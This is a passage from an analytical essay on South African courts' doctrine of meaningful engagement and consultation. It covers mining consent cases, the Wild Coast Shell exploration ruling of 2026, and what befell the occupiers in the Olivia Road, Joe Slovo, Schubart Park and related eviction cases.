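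The 2002 mining statute, by contrast, requires only consultation. Two 2018 cases tested whether a company with a mining right could rely on that lower standard where people held informal rights to the land.

In *Maledu and Others v Itereleng Bakgatla Mineral Resources (Pty) Limited and Another* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa unanimously overturned the eviction of thirteen families of the Lesetlheng community from a farm in North West Province. The community had bought the farm about a century earlier, but racist laws had barred it from owning the land, so the farm remained in trust. Two mining companies had persuaded the High Court to evict the families and forbid them to farm there. ESCR-Net's *Grace Maledu and Others v. Itereleng Bakgatla Mineral Resources (Pty) Limited* explains that the companies had failed to consult and negotiate with the holders of the informal rights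 and to seek their consent.

A month later, the High Court in Pretoria decided *Baleni v Minister of Mineral Resources*, which Duduzile Baleni and 128 others had brought over a proposed mine at Xolobeni in the Eastern Cape. The judge saw no reason why the two statutes could not operate together. Corruption Watch's *Baleni v Minister of Mineral Resources* (2022) summarises the ruling as requiring the minister to obtain the community's full and informed consent, according to its own customary processes, before granting a mining right. The International Commission of Jurists' *South Africa* (2018) welcomed the ruling for recognising free, prior and informed consent, a standard from international law. *Baleni* is only a High Court decision, but Meyer (2020) notes that the judge was following *Maledu*.

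A consent rule changes what happens when talks fail. At Joe Slovo, the 45-week timetable applied if the parties could not agree on new dates, so officials could simply wait. At Xolobeni, if the community refuses, the mine cannot go ahead unless the company wins consent with a better offer or the state expropriates the land. The company therefore has to find out what people want before it spends much money, and showing a court that it held meetings is not enough.

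Requiring consent also makes it more important who speaks for the community. A company that only has to consult gains little by choosing friendly representatives, because it can go ahead whatever they say. Once it needs consent, it has a strong reason to get a signature from whichever leader will give one. Requiring it to follow the community's own customs makes this harder.

O'Regan's concern about other people applies to mining too. A refusal at Xolobeni could deprive people elsewhere of jobs, and the mining statute exists partly to open the country's resources to more people. But Parliament chose to require consent in IPILRA, while the judges in Joe Slovo would have had to create a consent rule themselves, for people who had no recognised right to the land. That is a good reason not to require consent at Joe Slovo, but it does not explain why residents had to accept such poor consultation.

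### Has process replaced substance?

Scholars disagree about whether the duty to engage gives poor people a say or lets judges avoid deciding what the state owes them. Critics point to questions the Constitutional Court left open, such as whether Johannesburg's housing plan was adequate and how much water is enough. Danie Brand calls this proceduralisation, meaning that judges examine how an authority made its decision instead of what people must receive. Stuart Wilson, who advised the Olivia Road occupiers, and Jackie Dugard object that the Court sends poor people back to the political system whose failures drove them to sue. The Phiri residents had already tried talking to officials and protesting before they sued.

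Sandra Liebenberg's criticism is narrower, since she generally defends the Court's test of reasonableness. She approved of the judges' closer control over engagement in Joe Slovo, but accused them of a "willingness to effectively condone the inadequate consultation processes". She also worries that people may give up their rights during negotiations. A family that needs somewhere to sleep next week may accept less than the Constitution promises, and a judge can't easily spot this if no court has decided what the minimum is.

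In one respect, the Joe Slovo order was better than its reputation. The Court fixed the size of the units and the share of new homes for residents, so residents could not bargain them away. The Court set no such minimum in Olivia Road, although the occupiers there had more influence over the result.

Pieterse replies to the critics that few poor people can litigate, and that a court that redesigns a housing or water scheme for those who do may harm others who are not part of the case. He thinks judges help more people by making sure that public institutions listen. He also denies that the Court always defers, adopting Katharine Young's view that it intervenes more firmly when the state is unresponsive. He cites Kent Roach and Geoff Budlender, who wrote in 2005 about when judges should supervise a government. In December 2013, for example, the Court stopped Johannesburg from removing informal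 traders from the city centre, including those who obeyed the bylaws, after negotiations had failed.

The institutions for engagement are the weak point in Pieterse's defence. He reviews research which found that many ward committees, the main official forum for residents of large cities, barely function. Residents often experience consultation on development plans as technical meetings about decisions that officials have already made. His defence therefore depends on judges checking the quality of the process before they defer to it. In Joe Slovo, the judges found serious faults in the process but still approved the eviction.

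Ray is more hopeful about engagement than the critics, but he too thinks judges must sometimes decide what people are entitled to. His example of what goes wrong when they don't is *Mamba* (2008). Xenophobic violence had driven tens of thousands of people from their homes, and the province of Gauteng wanted to close the camps where some of them were sheltering. The Constitutional Court temporarily barred the province from closing the camps completely, and ordered it to engage with the residents and the organisations supporting them. Officials took this to mean keeping people informed. They attended a single meeting in the first weeks, according to one of the organisations, and began closing the camps even after a second order. The Consortium for Refugees and Migrants in South Africa, which had brought the case, withdrew it that October.

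The wording of the engagement order was almost the same as in Olivia Road, so Ray looks to the pressure on the authorities to explain the different outcomes. Johannesburg had faced a High Court injunction and was already changing its policy, whereas Gauteng had won in the High Court and was committed to closing the camps. He recommends that judges set an agenda, stop the disputed action during the talks and penalise parties who do not take part properly.

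He expects more from political engagement, which begins while officials are still planning. He relies on Charles Epp's research in the United States, which found that agencies build rights into their training and procedures when lasting, organised groups can credibly threaten to sue them. This is an answer to the objection that engagement leaves poor people at the mercy of politics, because the threat of a lawsuit strengthens their political position.

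The threat works only if officials believe it. Ray welcomed the detailed Joe Slovo order, but cities learned from the same decision that a large project can survive bad consultation. Pieterse thinks Ray underestimates how often the Court sides with the state in such cases. Authorities still face a risk, however. In 2026, the Constitutional Court of South Africa declared in *Adonisi v Minister for Transport and Public Works* that the Western Cape government had failed to engage meaningfully with the public over the disposal of a property in Sea Point, Cape Town.

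Ray also suggests settling some legal questions before the talks begin. In *Mamba*, for example, the Court could have ruled that the province was not allowed to close the camps without a plan for reintegrating the refugees, and left the details to engagement. The province would then have needed the talks in order to close the camps.

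## What do courts do when engagement was missing or defective?

Ray wanted judges to make engagement necessary for officials. In October 2009, four months after Joe Slovo, the Constitutional Court stopped a provincial legislature from making it unnecessary. Section 16 of KwaZulu-Natal's law to eliminate slums required owners of occupied land to start eviction proceedings by a date that a provincial minister would set. If an owner did not, the municipality had to. Abahlali baseMjondolo, a shack dwellers' movement that began in Durban, challenged the section.

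The Court struck down section 16 in *Abahlali baseMjondolo Movement SA v Premier of KwaZulu-Natal*. Moseneke, writing for the majority, reasoned that engagement means little if a municipality must start eviction proceedings regardless of what it hears. Yacoob, who had written the Olivia Road judgment, dissented. He read section 16 as allowing eviction proceedings only after proper engagement, so a municipality could not sue if the talks showed that it could upgrade the settlement in place. Moseneke thought the wording of the section did not allow that reading.

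The judges disagreed about the statute, but both readings required engagement before the eviction case. Making a municipality go back and engage is the mildest consequence a court can impose for skipping it, since it only causes delay.

### When Parliament does not listen

A court can invalidate a law if the legislature failed to involve the public in making it. In 2006 Doctors for Life, an association of doctors that opposes abortion, challenged four health statutes. It argued that the National Council of Provinces, the house of Parliament that represents the provinces, had passed them without inviting written submissions or holding proper hearings.

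In *Doctors for Life International v Speaker of the National Assembly*, Justice Ngcobo asked whether the legislature had acted reasonably. He held that it must give people a meaningful opportunity to take part and help them use it. How much it must do depends on how important the law is and how severely it affects people. Time and money count too, but a legislature cannot drop hearings merely to save them. Judges also consider what the legislature itself thought appropriate. This counted against the National Council of Provinces, which had decided that two of the bills, on abortion and traditional healers, needed provincial hearings. Most provinces then ran out of time to hold them.

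The Court declared both statutes invalid, because involving the public is part of how a bill becomes law. It suspended the declaration for 18 months, and Parliament later enacted both laws again.

The Court did much the same in *Mogale v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2023), which concerned the Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act. Critics feared that the Act would let traditional councils make land deals with companies without the consent of the people living there. Legislators had held hearings, but had often announced them at short notice, chosen venues rural people could not easily reach, or failed to provide the bill in a language people could read. The Court unanimously found the Act invalid and gave Parliament 24 months, until the end of May 2025, to pass a properly made law. The Western Cape government and the City of Cape Town have since challenged the Public Procurement Act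 of 2024 on the same ground.

A suspension is hard on the people who won the case, because the unlawful Act still applies to them until the deadline. They are also guaranteed only a better process, after which Parliament may pass the same law. But there is good reason to suspend, since only Parliament can replace the law, and a court that stopped it from trying again would be taking over its job. The case for giving a company with an unlawful licence the same second chance is less clear, and South Africa's two highest courts disagreed about it in a case over oil exploration.

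### The right to explore the Wild Coast

The Wild Coast is a 250-kilometre stretch of the Eastern Cape. Many of its people live by fishing and gathering shellfish, and some communities believe their ancestors live in the sea. Mashona Wetu Dlamini, a traditional healer and one of the people who brought the case, sits on the council of Duduzile Baleni, who led the Xolobeni mining case.

In February 2013 Impact Africa, an oil and gas company, applied for a right to explore 45,838 square kilometres of sea, from the shore out to a depth of about 4,000 metres. After the Petroleum Agency of South Africa accepted the application, Impact had to consult the people it would affect and write an environmental management programme. Its consultants drew up a list of interested parties, advertised in four newspapers, put the draft programme on a website for 30 days, held meetings in three towns and met a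 representative of the region's monarchs. They compiled the comments and made no substantive changes to the programme.

The government granted the right in April 2014 and renewed it in 2017 and 2021, without announcing any of these decisions to the people affected. Shell acquired a half share in 2021. The communities first learned of the right that October, when Shell's consultants gave notice that a ship would tow airguns along the coast and fire pressurised air at the seabed, using the echoes to show where oil or gas might lie.

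A judge turned away the first case, brought by a group that included anglers and environmental organisations, because the group had not shown a well-grounded fear of irreparable harm. The communities brought a second case within days of the first, and on 28 December 2021 Judge Bloem barred Shell's survey until the courts had decided whether its exploration right was lawful. He wrote that if Shell had consulted the communities, it would have learned of their beliefs about the sea and could have discussed with them how to limit the harm.

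### Notice, information, opportunity

In September 2022 three judges of the High Court in Makhanda set aside the grant and both renewals in *Sustaining the Wild Coast NPC v Minister of Mineral Resources and Energy*. Mbenenge (2022), writing for the court, found that Impact had not given the communities proper notice, the information they needed, or an opportunity to respond.

Three of the four newspapers were in English and one was in Afrikaans, but most people on the Wild Coast speak isiXhosa or isiMpondo. None of the papers reached the communities that brought the case. Mbenenge suggested that a notice in an isiXhosa newspaper or on a popular radio station would have worked better. The consultants had emailed the background document and put further information on a website, but most people in the Amadiba community had neither email nor internet access.

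Few of them could have taken part anyway, because the consultants had built their list from people involved in earlier studies of the area. The consultants did not identify those studies, and nothing showed that the communities had been part of them. Nor did they speak to residents directly, although traditional leaders had urged them to. Mbenenge wrote that consulting a monarch on behalf of all his subjects has no place in a constitutional democracy.

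The companies replied that they had followed the regulation on publicity, which required little more than a notice and a newspaper advertisement, and that the communities should have challenged the regulation if they thought it too weak. Mbenenge doubted that the companies had complied even with that, since he found no sign of a notice on any board the public could reach. But his main answer was that officials and companies must apply the regulation in line with the Constitution and the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act (PAJA). Consultation is a genuine two-way process that aims, as far as possible, at consensus, and it takes more than "the mere ticking of a checklist".

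Lawyers at the hearing also debated what the communities would have said. Mbenenge considered this irrelevant, because people are entitled to meaningful consultation even if they turn out to have little to say. Without that rule, a company could excuse almost any failure by arguing that consultation would have changed nothing, and the people it ignored would have to prove otherwise.

Mbenenge also found that the decision-maker had not considered the possible harm to marine life, the communities' livelihoods and spiritual practices, climate change, or a statute that protects the coast. The environmental programme promised jobs and government revenue without explaining where they would come from. He attributed some of these gaps to the poor consultation, since the communities would have raised these matters if asked.

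Rankin (2023), in *Defending the Rights of Local Communities against Box-Ticking Exercises*, welcomed the ruling as a rejection of consultation through leaders alone. At the time, she worked for the Legal Resources Centre, which represented some of the applicants. She was too hopeful in writing that the ruling would end the superficial protection that mining law had given communities, though she noted that an appeal was pending.

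### A chance to cure the defect

In *Minister of Mineral Resources and Energy v Sustaining the Wild Coast NPC* (2024), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal agreed that the right was unlawful. Judge Ponnan called the consultation "more illusory than real" and held that Impact had a duty to consult the communities meaningfully. That duty came partly from the mining statute, which requires applicants to consult, and partly from PAJA, because the communities held customary fishing rights.

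Ponnan faulted the High Court for stopping there. Having found the right unlawful, it should have gone on to ask what remedy would be just and equitable. He listed several facts that the High Court had not weighed:

- Almost eight years had passed between the grant and the challenge.
- The companies had spent about R1.1 billion.
- They could renew the right only once more.
- The government had since placed a moratorium on new exploration rights along the whole coast, so they might never get another.

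Ponnan also cited *Mazibuko*, the Phiri water meter case, for the view that it is disproportionate to undo an entire project because of an imperfect process. The Constitutional Court had shown this leniency towards Johannesburg in 2009, and Ponnan's reliance on it helped an oil company.

The spending counted for less than the total suggests. Ponnan described it as money the companies had spent in reliance on the official decisions, but he dated it from 2012. Impact did not get the right until April 2014, so any earlier spending was in the hope of getting it.

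The companies had applied for the last renewal in July 2023, and under the mining statute a right stays in force until the government decides such an application. Ponnan therefore suspended the High Court's order until that decision. He reasoned that officials could hold a further public participation process as part of the renewal to cure the earlier defects. He thought this process would have a good start because the litigation had already identified the people concerned and produced about 4,000 pages of their objections.

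The order did not mention consultation. It left open who would run it, what they would have to tell people, and whether the minister could refuse the renewal because of what people said. Natural Justice and Greenpeace, two of the organisations in the case, also complained that no party had asked for this order and that the judges had not invited argument on it. If so, the court tried to remedy a failure to consult without hearing the parties on the remedy. Shell disputed the complaint, pointing out that the minister had raised the idea of a suspension.

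### Why seven judges refused a second chance

The Constitutional Court reversed the suspension on 14 August 2026 by seven votes to two, with Justice Jody Kollapen writing for the majority. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), a note for journalists that does not bind the judges, sets out both sides' reasoning in detail. Kollapen agreed that the High Court had failed to weigh everyone's interests, so the appeal court was free to choose a remedy afresh, but he thought it had chosen badly.

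His first objection was that a company has to consult before the government decides whether to grant an exploration right. At the renewal stage, the statute does not provide for the kind of consultation that could have justified refusing the right in the first place. The lawyers for Natural Justice and Greenpeace went further and argued that the minister must renew a right if the company meets certain administrative requirements. On that reading, nothing residents said at renewal meetings could have given the minister a lawful reason to refuse.

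New consultation also would not have fixed every fault. The appeal court had treated the other faults as consequences of the poor consultation, but the decision-maker's failure to consider climate change or the coastal statute was a separate fault. As Kollapen noted, the appeal judges gave no guidance on how the new consultation would work or how its results would affect the renewal.

That settled the question of the suspension, but the Court could still have sent the 2013 application back for officials to reconsider after proper consultation. Kollapen held that sending a matter back is only the default, and that a court should first look for the remedy that does most for the people whose rights the authority violated. He gave several reasons for not sending the application back.

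One was dignity. He wrote that consultation gives people "a seat at the table" when others are making decisions about their lives, and that this is valuable whether or not it changes the outcome. GroundUp's *Court victory for Wild Coast activists* quotes him as writing that an offer of consultation over ten years late "is not curative". In his view, it would imply to the communities that the violation had been merely procedural.

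Another was that Impact had helped cause the problem. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa, Kollapen thought that the company had contributed to the unlawfulness "in disturbing ways" and could not reasonably have believed that meaningful consultation had taken place. He distinguished such a company from one that innocently receives an unlawful benefit. Winstanley (2026), in *Sustaining the Wild Coast*, a bulletin for South African lawyers, points out that Impact's material contribution to the defects was enough, even without bad faith.

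The age of the application made this worse. Impact had prepared it in 2013, and by 2026 the facts and the law had changed so much that officials would have needed substantial new information. Kollapen concluded that Impact would be making a new application under the old one's name, and he saw little reason to let a company at fault improve a case it had failed to make properly the first time. Impact would also have escaped the moratorium, and a fresh grant would have come with three more renewals.

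He considered the R1.1 billion but refused to let it decide the case. Natural Justice's *Community rights come first* (2026) quotes him as writing that any other remedy "would allow financial investment to outweigh grave constitutional violations". He was also sceptical about the jobs that exploration might bring, asking who would get them, how secure they would be and what the communities would lose in exchange.

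### The dissent

Justice Owen Rogers accepted that Impact had not genuinely consulted the communities and that officials had not properly considered their cultural, religious and environmental concerns, but he disagreed about what should follow. Justice Katharine Savage, who wrote the 2025 article on constitutional complaints, joined him.

Rogers thought that the appeal court's remedy needed better drafting but that the Constitutional Court had no grounds to overturn it. If the Constitutional Court did intervene, he thought it could order officials to consult properly and decide the 2013 application again. He would have limited any new right to three years with no renewals, which also addressed Kollapen's worry about a windfall of extra renewals. The communities would then have had a real chance to influence the decision, and the companies might not have lost everything they had spent.

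The disagreement was partly technical. Rogers held that the Petroleum Agency's 2013 acceptance of Impact's application was a separate decision with its own legal effects. Nobody had overturned that decision, so in Rogers's view the application was still pending after the Court cancelled the grant. Kollapen saw the acceptance as one stage in a single process and concluded that nothing was left to decide.

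PAJA lets a court substitute its own decision for an official's only in exceptional cases. Rogers argued that the majority had in effect refused the application without meeting that test, and without anyone having asked it to. The application was now in what he called a "twilight zone", neither granted nor refused, with no prospect that anyone could ever grant it.

He also disagreed with the majority on the facts, seeing no evidence that circumstances had changed so much that officials could not reconsider the application. He read the moratorium as exempting applications lodged before 2018, as Impact's was. According to GroundUp, he thought that Shell could not be blamed for the poor consultation and that Impact's conduct was "not so egregious" that it should lose any chance of a licence.

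Rogers also thought it fanciful that companies would skimp on consultation if courts let them repeat it later, because applicants spend a great deal and take large risks, and few would gamble on having to do everything twice. He feared more broadly that judges would turn a decision about one case into a fixed rule against sending a matter back whenever the defects were serious.

### Can later consultation cure an earlier failure?

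Kollapen did not say that it never can. Winstanley reads the majority as holding only that this renewal procedure could not do it, and she advises that whether another renewal or amendment procedure could will depend on the statute behind it. So the fixed rule Rogers feared does not yet exist. But his fear had some basis, because Kollapen reasoned that such a remedy would set a precedent and encourage applicants to bypass consultation, and that reasoning applies to far more than oil.

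Much of the majority's reasoning depends on the facts. If Impact had applied in 2024 instead of 2013, Kollapen could not have argued that reconsidering the application would amount to starting again. If a careless official had caused the whole problem, no company would have been at fault. Shell is a harder case, since it bought into a right that Impact had already obtained. Kollapen held that neither company was innocent, because neither had tried to engage with the wider communities. A buyer can also check how a seller got its licence, and Winstanley expects buyers and lenders to check this more carefully now.

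Much of the result's severity came from the moratorium. A company that loses a licence because it consulted badly can usually apply for another. It loses time and money, as the municipality in Port Elizabeth did, but it can still consult properly. Without the moratorium, the two judgments would have differed mainly over whether Impact had to file new papers.

Kollapen's argument about sequence is the most useful one for other cases, and it depends least on anyone's conduct. Later consultation can cure a defect only if the decision-maker can still say no. Engagement could still work in Olivia Road after four years of dispute because the City had not yet evicted anyone, and it changed its offer during the talks. On this view, the order in Joe Slovo was wrong because it required engagement on the timetable but not on whether residents had to leave. However, the argument does not defeat Rogers's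 proposal, since officials considering the 2013 application afresh could have refused it.

Kollapen's argument against that proposal depended on dignity, and it is difficult to limit. If later consultation can never restore the dignity of people an authority ignored, then no late consultation is good enough, including the kind the Court has ordered in its own housing cases. The argument is more convincing as a reason for caution, because late consultation is worth less to people the longer an authority ignores them and the more it builds on its decision in the meantime.

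On incentives, Rogers is probably right that no company plans to lose a court case and then consult. But companies decide how much effort to put into consultation, and Impact chose newspapers that its audience could not read. Rogers expected large investments to make companies careful, but Impact's did not, and when the communities sued, the appeal court counted that investment in the companies' favour. The officials at Joe Slovo had benefited in a similar way because thousands of households had already moved. Kollapen's ruling takes away some of that advantage, which I think is its main contribution to the law of engagement.

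Investors bear the cost, and some politicians object. In Parliament of South Africa's *Environmental considerations alone must not stall South Africa's exploration* (2026), Mikateko Mahlaule, who chairs the committee on mineral and petroleum resources, accepted the judgment but warned that prolonged legal uncertainty could drive away investment and jobs. But the government was partly responsible for the delay. The law gives people 180 days to challenge a decision once they know of it or could reasonably be expected to, and both lower courts held that this period began only in late 2021 because no official had announced the grant. If the government had published a notice in 2014, any challenge would probably have come years earlier, before the companies had spent most of their money.

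Under the judgment, the government may still approve fossil fuel projects if companies consult properly and follow environmental law before they invest, as van der Berg (2026) explains in *South Africa's top court blocked Shell's Wild Coast oil search*. In Verfassungsblog's *The Constitution Meets the Climate* (2026), she adds a reason to consult early that is separate from dignity. Scientists can assess what a seismic survey does to marine life, but only the communities can explain what the sea means to them and how they use it, so an official who decides without them lacks evidence that no expert report contains.

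### Why it takes a court

The mining statute normally requires people to appeal internally before they go to court. But the minister had publicly described objections to such projects as "apartheid and colonialism of a special type", and Mbenenge held that an appeal would have been futile. It would also have been too slow, since the survey was about to begin. Officials ignored a request from Natural Justice and Greenpeace for copies of the decisions and the reasons for them, and the applicants first saw the details when the litigation forced the government to hand over its records.

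The South African Human Rights Commission is cheaper to use because it investigates complaints for free, but it cannot issue binding directives. The Constitutional Court, which had relied on the Commission to monitor the government in *Grootboom*, confirmed this limit in 2026 in *South African Human Rights Commission v Agro Data CC*. People living on a farm in Mpumalanga had complained that the owner restricted their use of borehole water. The Commission directed the owner to restore it, and the owner did not comply.

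The Constitution empowers the Commission to investigate, report and take steps to secure redress, including going to court on someone's behalf. There is a case for not letting it make binding orders as well, because a body that may argue for the complainant in court is badly placed to judge the complaint. But without that power, an authority or a company can lawfully disregard the Commission's view of what it owes people unless someone persuades a judge to order it to comply.

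Judges can also act before harm occurs. Bloem's interim order kept the survey ships away for the four and a half years that the rest of the case took. If Shell had completed the survey in early 2022, the later judgments could have cancelled the right but not undone any harm to the sea or the people who depend on it.

All of this depends on people being able to get to court. In Natural Justice's statement after the judgment, Sazise Maxwell Pekayo, a fisher from Kei Mouth and one of the applicants, said the communities had not known they could challenge the government until they met the lawyers and organisations who helped them. Without that help, he thought, companies would probably already have been drilling. He also said that some of the communities' own leaders had been willing to offer the sea to the companies.

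## What did engagement achieve for the people involved?

The Wild Coast communities wanted to stop an oil and gas project, and the Court stopped it by cancelling the exploration right. People facing eviction need somewhere to live. A court can order a city to talk to them, but the housing they get depends on what officials do over the following years, as budgets, mayors and developers change. Some of what happened after the housing judgments therefore had little to do with engagement.

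### Olivia Road: temporary rooms that stayed temporary

More than 400 people left the two Olivia Road buildings without a forced eviction, according to ESCR-Net (2009). Those from one building, San Jose, moved to MBV 1 and Old Perm in Hillbrow in 2008. One of them was a woman whom *A place for the poor?*, by Royston, Molopi and Budlender, calls Nomsa Nkabinde. All three worked for the Socio-Economic Rights Institute (SERI), a Johannesburg organisation that does research and represents poor people in court, and Royston had advised the Olivia Road occupiers.

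Nkabinde had already been evicted once, along with her partner and their three children, from a building that was due for renovation. They lived on the street until a passer-by told them about San Jose in 2005. After the second case she had a room to go to.

The location also mattered, because at San Jose she had made a living by collecting recyclable material from bins in the city centre. The Supreme Court of Appeal would have let the City rehouse her anywhere within its boundaries. The City had begun converting inner-city buildings before the engagement order, so the rooms were largely the result of an earlier change of policy. The talks probably had more effect on who got the rooms and on what terms.

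Permanent housing did not follow. In April 2009 the City was still finalising its plans, and in July 2016 Nkabinde was still in MBV 1. Royston and her colleagues, writing that month at the launch of a SERI research series, reported that the City neglected maintenance, cleaning and security there, and that the building was deteriorating so fast it could become uninhabitable. They expected temporary accommodation to become permanent wherever people had no affordable long-term housing to move to.

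A public inquiry reached much the same conclusion nine years later, after a fatal fire in another inner-city building. According to the Khampepe Commission's *Report on Part (a)(ii)* (2025), the City's emergency accommodation is meant to last six months but has become permanent because residents have nowhere to go afterwards. The City had nine such buildings. It emptied one in December 2024, and only one of the other eight was still in good condition.

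The 2007 agreement set no date for the permanent homes, and after the Constitutional Court ruled, nobody had to report to a judge on whether the City was building them.

### Joe Slovo: an eviction that never took place

At Joe Slovo, the Court approved the eviction and ordered engagement about how to carry it out, but neither the eviction nor the engagement took place. In September 2009, three months after the judgment, the Court suspended the eviction order indefinitely at the request of Tokyo Sexwale, the national housing minister. *State turns against shack dwellers* (Hromnik, 2009) reported that he had "grave concerns" about the practical, social, financial and legal consequences of the move.

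Hromnik found it hard to see how the judges could have overlooked those consequences, since earlier relocations had gone badly. About 1,000 families had moved from Joe Slovo to Delft to make way for the project's first phase, but very few of them got one of the 705 rental flats it produced. Thubelisha, the government's development company, was moving only ten families a year from the temporary camp into permanent houses in Delft, a rate at which rehousing a community of 4,000 families would have taken 400 years.

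The authorities then proposed to upgrade the settlement where it stood, and told the Court that the residents and their lawyers had received the idea well. On 31 March 2011 the Court discharged the eviction order. By then, the Mail & Guardian reported, the government had promised that the whole project would go to current and former residents, instead of the 70% in the 2009 order. Residents would have to move only if they had a new house to move to.

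The engagement order did little to stop the relocation, because the judges found that there had been "little or no engagement on the relocation process". Politics probably mattered more. The April 2009 elections, held between the hearing and the judgment, had brought in Sexwale and put the Democratic Alliance (DA), then the national opposition, in charge of the Western Cape. Neither Sexwale nor the new provincial ministers had designed the relocation, so they could abandon it without admitting their own mistake.

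The government also cited concern about whether the project was financially viable. The minimum standards in the Court's order may have added to that concern, in which case they did more for residents than the talks. The appeal also gave residents more time. The High Court had granted the eviction in March 2008, and without an appeal many residents would probably have been in Delft before the election.

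These events also weaken the reasoning in the 2009 judgment. The judges had accepted that officials could not upgrade the settlement with people still living there. Less than two years later, the authorities proposed upgrading it on site.

### Schubart Park: a right to go home

The state built Schubart Park, a complex of four tower blocks near the centre of Pretoria, for civil servants in the 1970s. The City of Tshwane took it over in 1999 and let it decline. By 2011 about 700 families lived in three of the blocks, many of them unknown to the City.

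On 21 September 2011, after about ten days without water or electricity, some residents protested by burning tyres and throwing stones at police and vehicles. Two small fires broke out in one block. The police cleared that block and turned away everyone who came home from work that day. The fires were out by evening, but over the following week the residents still in the other two blocks had to leave as well. By the end of the month, between 3,000 and 5,000 people were on the streets or in temporary shelters.

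The residents' lawyers negotiated with City officials on the first night but made no progress. On the second night a High Court judge heard evidence that the buildings were too dangerous and refused to let the residents back. He told the two sides to draw up an order that would meet the residents' needs, but they could not agree on one. On 3 October he adopted the City's offer to provide temporary housing, refurbish the flats within 18 months if engineers thought it possible, and readmit people who could prove their right to live there and to be in South Africa.

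Froneman (2012), in *Schubart Park Residents' Association v City of Tshwane Metropolitan Municipality*, wrote for a unanimous Constitutional Court that no judge had lawfully ordered the residents' eviction and that they were entitled to go home as soon as reasonably possible. He called the City's offer "top-down" because the City would decide whether, when and for how long they could return (paragraph 50). He also noted that the City seemed to regard them as a nuisance.

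The Court ordered the two sides to try to agree on six matters (paragraph 53):

- who had been living there before the removals
- when those people would return
- how the City would help them to do so
- how they would pay for services afterwards
- where they would live in the meantime
- how to settle disagreements about any of this.

They had to report to the High Court on temporary accommodation by 30 November 2012 and on everything else by 31 January 2013. Froneman wanted engagement at every stage of the return, with the High Court supervising.

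The order came close to what Ray had recommended after the failure in *Mamba*. The judges settled the main legal question first, then set an agenda and reporting dates. They could not follow his other main recommendation, to stop the disputed action while the parties talked, because the City had emptied the buildings a year earlier.

The talks began well. Nine days after the judgment, the mayor announced that the City and the residents' committee had agreed on a panel of five neutral people, with a mediator to deal with deadlocks (SAnews, *City, residents' committee agree on mediation*, 2012). In a 2013 joint statement, the two sides agreed to refurbish the buildings as social housing (Lawyers for Human Rights, *Update on Schubart Park*).

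The City and the residents could not agree on who had lived in Schubart Park, and the City guaranteed homes only to people on both sides' lists. According to Lawyers for Human Rights' *Former Schubart Park residents unhappy with rehousing schedule*, the City also planned to let a private developer run the complex for 40 years, with returning residents paying for their accommodation. In The New Age's *Schubart Park row simmers*, the coordinator of the residents' committee complained that the council had agreed to house people in Clarina, elsewhere in Pretoria, but had not done so.

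In 2016 the DA took over the city government and contested the developer's contract, which it believed was unlawful. The two sides settled about seven years later. Moatshe (2025), in *Tshwane aims to redevelop Schubart Park after years of neglect*, reported that the City had handed the site to the developer at the end of January 2025, with plans for about 1,300 units. That September, almost exactly fourteen years after the removals, hundreds of former residents marched to the City's headquarters to demand their flats back, according to Ngani (2025), in *Evicted but Not Forgotten*.

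The dispute with the developer, which the City blames, explains only part of the delay. In October 2011 the City offered to finish refurbishing within 18 months, by April 2013, three years before the DA took over. The more basic problem was that the City had little to lose by delaying. Johannesburg needed the Olivia Road occupiers out and could not easily remove them without a judge's approval, but Tshwane already had empty buildings, so the residents had nothing to withhold. The Court had set dates for reports but none for the return itself.

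### Deadlines and personal orders

Judges have also tried ordering a result and then enforcing it. In December 2010 Ekurhuleni, a municipality east of Johannesburg, declared the Bapsfontein informal settlement a disaster area because sinkholes were forming. It moved the residents to a distant site and demolished the homes of those who resisted. According to the South African Government's *Nthabiseng Pheko and 777 Others v Ekurhuleni Metropolitan Municipality* (2011), the Constitutional Court held that the municipality had needed a court order for the removals and demolitions and did not have one. The court ordered it to identify land for the residents' housing and to report back by 1 December 2012.

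The municipality missed the deadline. In 2015 the Court found that it had breached the order but was not in contempt, which requires a wilful breach in bad faith. The Court then brought the mayor, the municipal manager and the head of housing into the case, so that individuals would be accountable for what happened next. Unlike in *Grootboom*, the Court had continued to supervise the case, but this did not prevent the delay.

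*Blue Moonlight* produced a more definite order. A private owner wanted to evict about 100 people from a former carpet factory on Saratoga Avenue in Johannesburg. The City gave emergency housing to people it removed from dangerous buildings, but refused it to people evicted by private owners. The Supreme Court of Appeal found this distinction irrational and discriminatory in March 2011. That December the Constitutional Court gave the City until 1 April 2012, two weeks before the residents had to leave, to accommodate everyone named in a survey of the building.

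In March the occupiers went back to the Court, saying the City would miss the deadline, had left people off the list and had not engaged with them about the accommodation. According to the South African Government's *The occupiers of Saratoga Avenue versus City of Johannesburg Metropolitan Municipality*, the judges dismissed the application because it belonged in the High Court and the City still had time to comply. They did not decide whether the City had to engage, since the occupiers would not be homeless.

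That left a gap that soon affected the occupiers. The City moved them to two buildings, MBV 2 and a shelter called Ekuthuleni. Some of the City's temporary accommodation consists of dormitories, some of which separate men and women. A woman at MOTH, which housed people from a different eviction, told Royston and colleagues that the father of her child had left within a year because of this arrangement. At MBV 2, the managers began eviction proceedings against a couple who had both lost their jobs and could not pay the rent.

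The residents of Ekuthuleni had to sue again over its rules, which separated couples and locked everyone out during the day. The Constitutional Court struck them down in *Dladla* in 2017, more than five years after it had declined to rule on engagement. Talks about the accommodation before the move could have shown that couples wanted to live together, without another lawsuit.

Another Johannesburg case, *Hlophe*, shows how far judges will go to enforce a definite order. In 2013, after the City missed a deadline for rehousing occupiers, a High Court judge ordered the mayor, the city manager and the director of housing personally to take the steps needed to comply. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld this approach in 2015. It puts pressure on officials because a court can threaten a city manager with prison for contempt, which it cannot do to a city.

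Personal orders against officials work best when anyone can check compliance, for example by seeing whether 100 named people have rooms on 1 April. An order to engage meaningfully is harder to check, because the official can produce the minutes of a meeting and a judge must then assess how good the meeting was. But a deadline isn't enough on its own. In the case that led to the R12 million award, Johannesburg still failed to house 249 people.

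### Did officials change how they worked?

The Olivia Road ruling bound every municipality, but eight years later the Constitutional Court of South Africa was still explaining the basics of engagement. *Ngomane and Others v Govan Mbeki Municipality* (2016) involved about 200 families on municipal land in Kinross, a town in Mpumalanga. Most had been on the housing waiting list since 2002. After an eviction in 2013, they sheltered in a community hall and then a primary school. They tried several times to meet officials, who told them to go back where they had come from.

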